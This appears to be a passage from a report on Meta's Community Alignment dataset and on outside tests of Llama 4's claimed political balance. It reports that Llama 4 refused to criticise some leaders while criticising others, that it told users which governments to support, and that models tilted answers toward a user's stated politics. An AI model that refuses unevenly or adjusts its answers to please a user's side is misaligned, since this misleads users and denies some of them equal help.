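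The supplied prompts cover a narrower range of subjects than the ones annotators wrote themselves. Llama 3.3 70B generated the supplied prompts and was instructed to avoid politics, physical and mental health, misinformation, hate speech, and human and civil rights, among other subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but usually nobody else judged the responses to those prompts, so there was no other choice to compare with theirs. The part of the dataset that best measures disagreement therefore omits many of the most contested subjects.

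The dataset also misses any kind of answer that Llama 3.3 70B doesn't produce even when asked for diverse values.

### What researchers have done with it

The most demanding outside test found only a modest benefit from training on Community Alignment. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart into about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on either these pairs or Community Alignment, one country at a time. They measured how closely the model's answers to 900 dilemmas matched that country's scores on nine cultural dimensions in a separate study of managers. Training on Community Alignment brought a moderate improvement for India and none for Brazil. In blind comparisons of the two trained models, Indian evaluators had an estimated 62 percent probability of finding the PLURAL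 model's answer more typical of their country. For Brazilian evaluators the figure was 52 percent, which is no clear difference.

Agarwal and colleagues object that Community Alignment mostly records preferences over generic assistant answers and doesn't isolate the cultural values behind them. That is fair, but their test also requires something Meta did not set out to supply. The earlier survey found similar spreads of preference in all five countries on everyday prompts, so there is little reason to expect that training a model on Brazilians' choices would move it towards a distinctively Brazilian profile.

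They also found that after DPO on PLURAL, the models for different countries kept only about 18 percent of the variation between the countries' real profiles, compared with 30 percent after SFT. Better data alone may therefore not be enough to fix training, because current methods can lose most of the differences between countries even when the data contains them.

Other studies have also used the dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looks for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Among 9,432 English pairs, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5 percent of cases and less agreeable in 15.7 percent, so training on these pairs should do little to make a model more agreeable. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) makes use of the number of choices per person. Its 200 English-language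 annotators have a median of 225 pairs each, compared with 15 per person in PRISM's held-out test data. *MixDPO* (2026) compares a variant of DPO with the standard version on Community Alignment and PRISM, with HH as a more uniform control.

Some papers cite the work without using the data. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) lists it in a table of earlier datasets but builds its own test from Reddit discussions. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the monoculture finding but uses new ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. In its experiments, training on every rater's judgement reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on the majority verdict. This supports keeping disagreement in the data, but the experiments did not test NC sampling.

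## Llama 4: Meta's claims about political balance and the outside tests

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, five days before annotators began work on Community Alignment, so the dataset played no part in the claims Meta made that day. Meta promised that its new models would treat the two sides of political disputes more equally, which is a narrower subject than the values in everyday answers that Zhang and colleagues studied.

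### What Meta claimed

In the announcement, Meta wrote that all leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and blamed the kinds of training data available on the internet. It wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue, which resembles Overton pluralism, and to answer people of different views without judging them or favouring one side. It gave three measures of progress:

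- Llama 4 refused less than 2 percent of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3.
- "Unequal response refusals" made up less than 1 percent on a set of debated questions.
- Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Meta didn't publish its prompts, define a refusal or a strong lean, or say who or what graded the answers. It also didn't say which version of Grok it used, or whether the figures are for Scout or Maverick, the two Llama 4 models it released that day.

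The figure for strong lean is the hardest to interpret because Meta gave only a ratio. Halving the rate could mean that 20 percent of answers are still strongly slanted, or only 1 percent, depending on whether the original rate was 40 percent or 2 percent.

An unequal refusal presumably means that the model answers a request from one side and refuses the matching request from the other. A model that refuses 7 percent of prompts could treat up to 14 percent of pairs unequally, compared with up to 4 percent for a model that refuses 2 percent. Some of the drop in unequal refusals may therefore follow automatically from the drop in refusals overall. The rate also doesn't show which side is refused more often. A model that refused only the conservative request in nine pairs out of 1,000, and never refused only the liberal one, would have a rate of 0.9 percent, which is within Meta's limit.

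Instructions given to the model may also explain part of the change. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* suggests a system prompt for Llama 4. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's conversation. This one includes the instruction "do not refuse political prompts" and another never to lecture people to be nicer or more inclusive. Willison remarked in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that such prompts sometimes reveal problems that remained after training. Meta's announcement doesn't specify whether the tests used this prompt. If they did, a developer who leaves it out might see more refusals than Meta reported.

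### Answering both sides, but not equally well

Suppose a town is debating rent control. One councillor asks a chatbot for a speech in favour, and another asks for a speech against. The first gets four paragraphs with a tenant's story and a clear argument about evictions. The second gets two paragraphs, with a general remark that fewer homes might be built, followed by a concession that rent control protects vulnerable people.

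The model refused neither councillor, so it scores perfectly on both of Meta's refusal measures. A test for strong political lean could also miss the problem, because both councillors asked for one-sided speeches. A reader can see the unfairness only by comparing the two speeches.

### Anthropic's test with paired prompts

In November 2025, Anthropic ran a test of this kind on six models (*Measuring political bias in Claude*). It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair approaching the same topic from opposing political positions. Some prompts asked for persuasive essays, stories or jokes, and others asked the model to assess evidence or give an opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the model refused to answer.

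| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refusals | System prompt used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | Yes |

Llama 4 Maverick had both the lowest even-handedness score and the highest refusal rate. If the score is the share of pairs that passed the test, about 460 of its 1,350 pairs failed. Refusals can't explain all of these failures. At a refusal rate of 9 percent, at most 18 percent of the pairs contained a refusal, so at least 16 percent failed even though the model answered both prompts. The problem in the rent control example therefore seems fairly common.

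However, Anthropic did not report which side received the worse answers. A score of 66 percent shows that Llama 4 treated many pairs unequally, but it doesn't show that the model favoured the left.

Anthropic competes with Meta, wrote the test and used its own model as the judge. It also trains Claude to be even-handed and included instructions to that effect in Claude's system prompt for the test. Llama 4 ran with its own system prompt, while Gemini and GPT-5 had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences can affect the results. It published the prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can repeat the test with other settings.

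In the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic describes regrading a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5 instead of Claude as the judge. The two judges' even-handedness scores differed more for Llama 4 than for any other model. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed, in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it, or one side got a noticeably better argument.

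Claude's stricter reading seems closer to what even-handedness should mean, since someone who asks for an essay and gets a remark about complexity has not received the same help as someone who gets the essay. But the disagreement between the judges makes the 66 percent figure uncertain. Anthropic notes that the two judges' even-handedness scores correlated strongly across the models, at 0.86. This is only partly reassuring, because a correlation can stay high even when one judge scores the weakest model much higher than the other judge does.

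### Why the two companies' figures don't conflict

The 9 percent refusal rate in Anthropic's test doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's "below 2%", because the two companies used different kinds of prompts. Many of Anthropic's prompts were for persuasive or creative writing that favored one side, which a model may refuse more often than it refuses to answer a question. Meta said only that its prompts covered debated topics. The companies may also have counted refusals differently, since a vague reply about a topic's complexity could count as an answer in one test and a refusal in the other.

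Anthropic also didn't test Llama 3.3, so its results can't show whether Llama 4 improved on it. Llama 4 could be much more balanced than Llama 3.3 and still be less balanced than competing models.

Meta's comparison with Grok is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's test, in which Llama 4 scored 30 points below Grok 4. But Meta counted strongly slanted answers, while Anthropic compared the help models gave each side. Grok 4 also came out after Meta's announcement, so Meta must have used an earlier version.

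### Requests about other countries' leaders

Anthropic concentrated on American politics, and a later test found a much larger gap in refusals elsewhere. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026, including Llama 4 Maverick, for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places, five of which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities.

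Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but refused 30 percent (roughly 60 of 200) of those about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It wrote a flyer against Donald Trump every time, but refused all five requests for one against Xi Jinping and all five for one against the king of Thailand. The board sent its requests in English from Australia, so the model was not applying the law of the user's own country. The average refusal rates across the ten models were higher than Llama 4's, at 14 percent for the first group of countries and 34 percent for the second.

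These refusals have little to do with left and right, but they show how much a refusal rate depends on the prompts. When asked for the same kind of flyer, the same model can always refuse or never refuse, depending on who the target is. The board used a generic system prompt and counted evasive answers as refusals, and both choices may have affected the rate. It could not determine why the models behaved this way.

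The board also asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user should support a particular government. Claude models often declined to answer, while Llama 4 almost always answered. It told users to support leaders and governments in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Taiwan. Whenever it answered about leaders and governments in the five restrictive countries, it advised against supporting them.

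Many people would find those answers reasonable, but they show a tension between Meta's goals of making Llama refuse less and keeping it from favouring some views over others. When a user demands a yes or a no on a political question, a model can refuse or take a side. It can often meet both goals by explaining the arguments instead, but not if the tester counts that as a refusal, as the board did.

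### Whether Llama still leans left

*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable outside result for Meta. The researchers gave seven models a dozen established scales of political ideology and found a "modest lean" to the left in Llama 4 and a stronger one in GPT-4o. On a ten-question Pew Research Center index that runs from −10 (most liberal) to +10 (most conservative), Llama 4 was the only model to score zero, close to the American average. The researchers measured lean against each model's own estimate of how a typical American would answer, but they report that using the midpoints of the scales instead would change little.

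Brookings, a research institute in Washington, found less sign of change. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, its researchers gave seven chatbots the 62-question Political Compass Test and a shorter Pew quiz, then compared the answers with results from 2024. The five mainstream chatbots, including Llama, still leaned left, and only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. The researchers used the free version of Llama and did not give its version number, so they may not have tested Llama 4.

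When a chatbot declined to choose an answer, the Brookings researchers told it up to five times to pick one of the listed options. Such a test measures what a model answers when pressed, and Meta could have reduced the opinions Llama volunteers in ordinary conversation without changing those answers.

Another weakness of quizzes is that a model's answers may not predict how it votes on specific policies. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates answer, and all of them came out centre-left. He then asked nine leading models, including Llama 4 Maverick, to vote on 48 real referendums using summaries from the official voters' booklets. He left out Gemini, which refused almost every vote in the main test. The other eight tended to agree most with parties of the centre and centre-right, and a model's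 position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. The questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two, which may explain some of the drop in agreement with the left, but probably not the change in which parties the models agreed with most.

A model's answers also depend on how a question is worded and what the model is told about the user. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using matched questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Among the seven models with downloadable weights, changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of cases. When the researchers described the user as liberal or conservative, the models' answers moved towards the user's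 side.

This makes any single figure for political lean, including Meta's, harder to interpret. A model that agrees with whoever is talking to it might look balanced on average while telling liberals and conservatives different things. Meta wanted Llama to respond to different viewpoints without passing judgement, but its three measures can't distinguish that from adopting those viewpoints.

### How people judge the answers

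Unlike these tests, a study by Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked ordinary users for their opinion. Harrison (2025) describes it in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. The researchers collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven.

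One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. People rated this answer as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides, and people rated it as less biased.

*These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta's models came somewhere in the middle of the range. The study appeared only a month after Llama 4, so it may have covered an older version.

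The study also casts doubt on Grok as a standard of balance. Users rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, behind OpenAI's. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall 2025) reports that when the study was repeated in late summer 2025, users rated Grok as the most left-leaning of all. Yet Anthropic's test gave Grok 4 one of the highest scores for even-handedness, and Brookings found that Grok had moved right on one quiz but placed among "establishment liberals" on the other. In Barmettler's referendums, it voted No 94 percent of the time, whichever side had made the proposal. The phrase "comparable to Grok" is therefore hard to interpret unless Meta explains how it measured lean.

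### Where the lean comes from

Meta's explanation, that models lean left because of what is on the internet, is plausible but incomplete. Neuman and colleagues agree that the training text is part of the cause, because much of it comes from urban, educated and Western sources. But they also compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that it generally increased the liberal lean. Barmettler cites earlier work in which models started near the centre and moved left as developers trained them to follow instructions.

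If this is right, Meta and its competitors add some of the political lean when they turn a text predictor into an assistant. That part of the lean would also be easier to correct, since a company can change its fine-tuning more easily than it can change what is on the internet. Meta described the general stages of Llama 4's fine-tuning in its announcement, but not what it did in any of them to reduce political bias.

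### The dispute over Meta's aim

The best argument for Meta's aim is that users of both parties notice a slant and prefer answers without one. In the repeated study, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers that people had rated as unslanted. Partisans rated answers slanted towards their own side more highly than their opponents did, but they still preferred the unslanted answers. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on matters unrelated to the research.

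Critics objected to Meta's choice of which bias to address. 404 Media, in *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*, contrasted the announcement with years of warnings from researchers about bias in language models, facial recognition and image generators. Much of that research concerns race and gender. Meta titled its discussion "Addressing bias in LLMs", but all three of its measures concern political and social debates. A model could do well on all of them and still write worse references for women than for men. Meta's stated goal of "eliminating overall bias" is therefore much broader than the evidence it offered, though this doesn't make political balance a bad aim.

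Another objection is that some questions don't have two equally good sides. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that this was for each person to decide. Hall, who favours less slanted answers, uses this example to argue that a model should explain both sides when a dispute is about values or the evidence is mixed, but state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. Meta's announcement doesn't make this distinction. If Llama followed Meta's promise to articulate both sides when answering a settled medical question, it could make a discredited treatment look respectable.

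Even on questions of value, a balanced answer is not free of politics. Hall warned in his interview with Harrison that neutrality can reinforce the status quo. Brookings considers true neutrality impossible and worries that political pressure could push companies to build conservative values into their models and call the result neutral. In July 2025, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order came three months after Llama 4's release, so it did not prompt Meta's claims, but Meta had already loosened its moderation of political content on its platforms earlier that year.

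Hall also objects to AI companies grading themselves. OpenAI, too, tested its own models and reported less political bias in GPT-5 than in earlier ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Hall and his co-authors found that language models often rate slant differently from people, which is a problem for any test with an AI judge, including Anthropic's. Other researchers can check Anthropic's results by giving its prompts to human raters, but they can't check Meta's three figures this way because Meta has not released the prompts or answers behind them.
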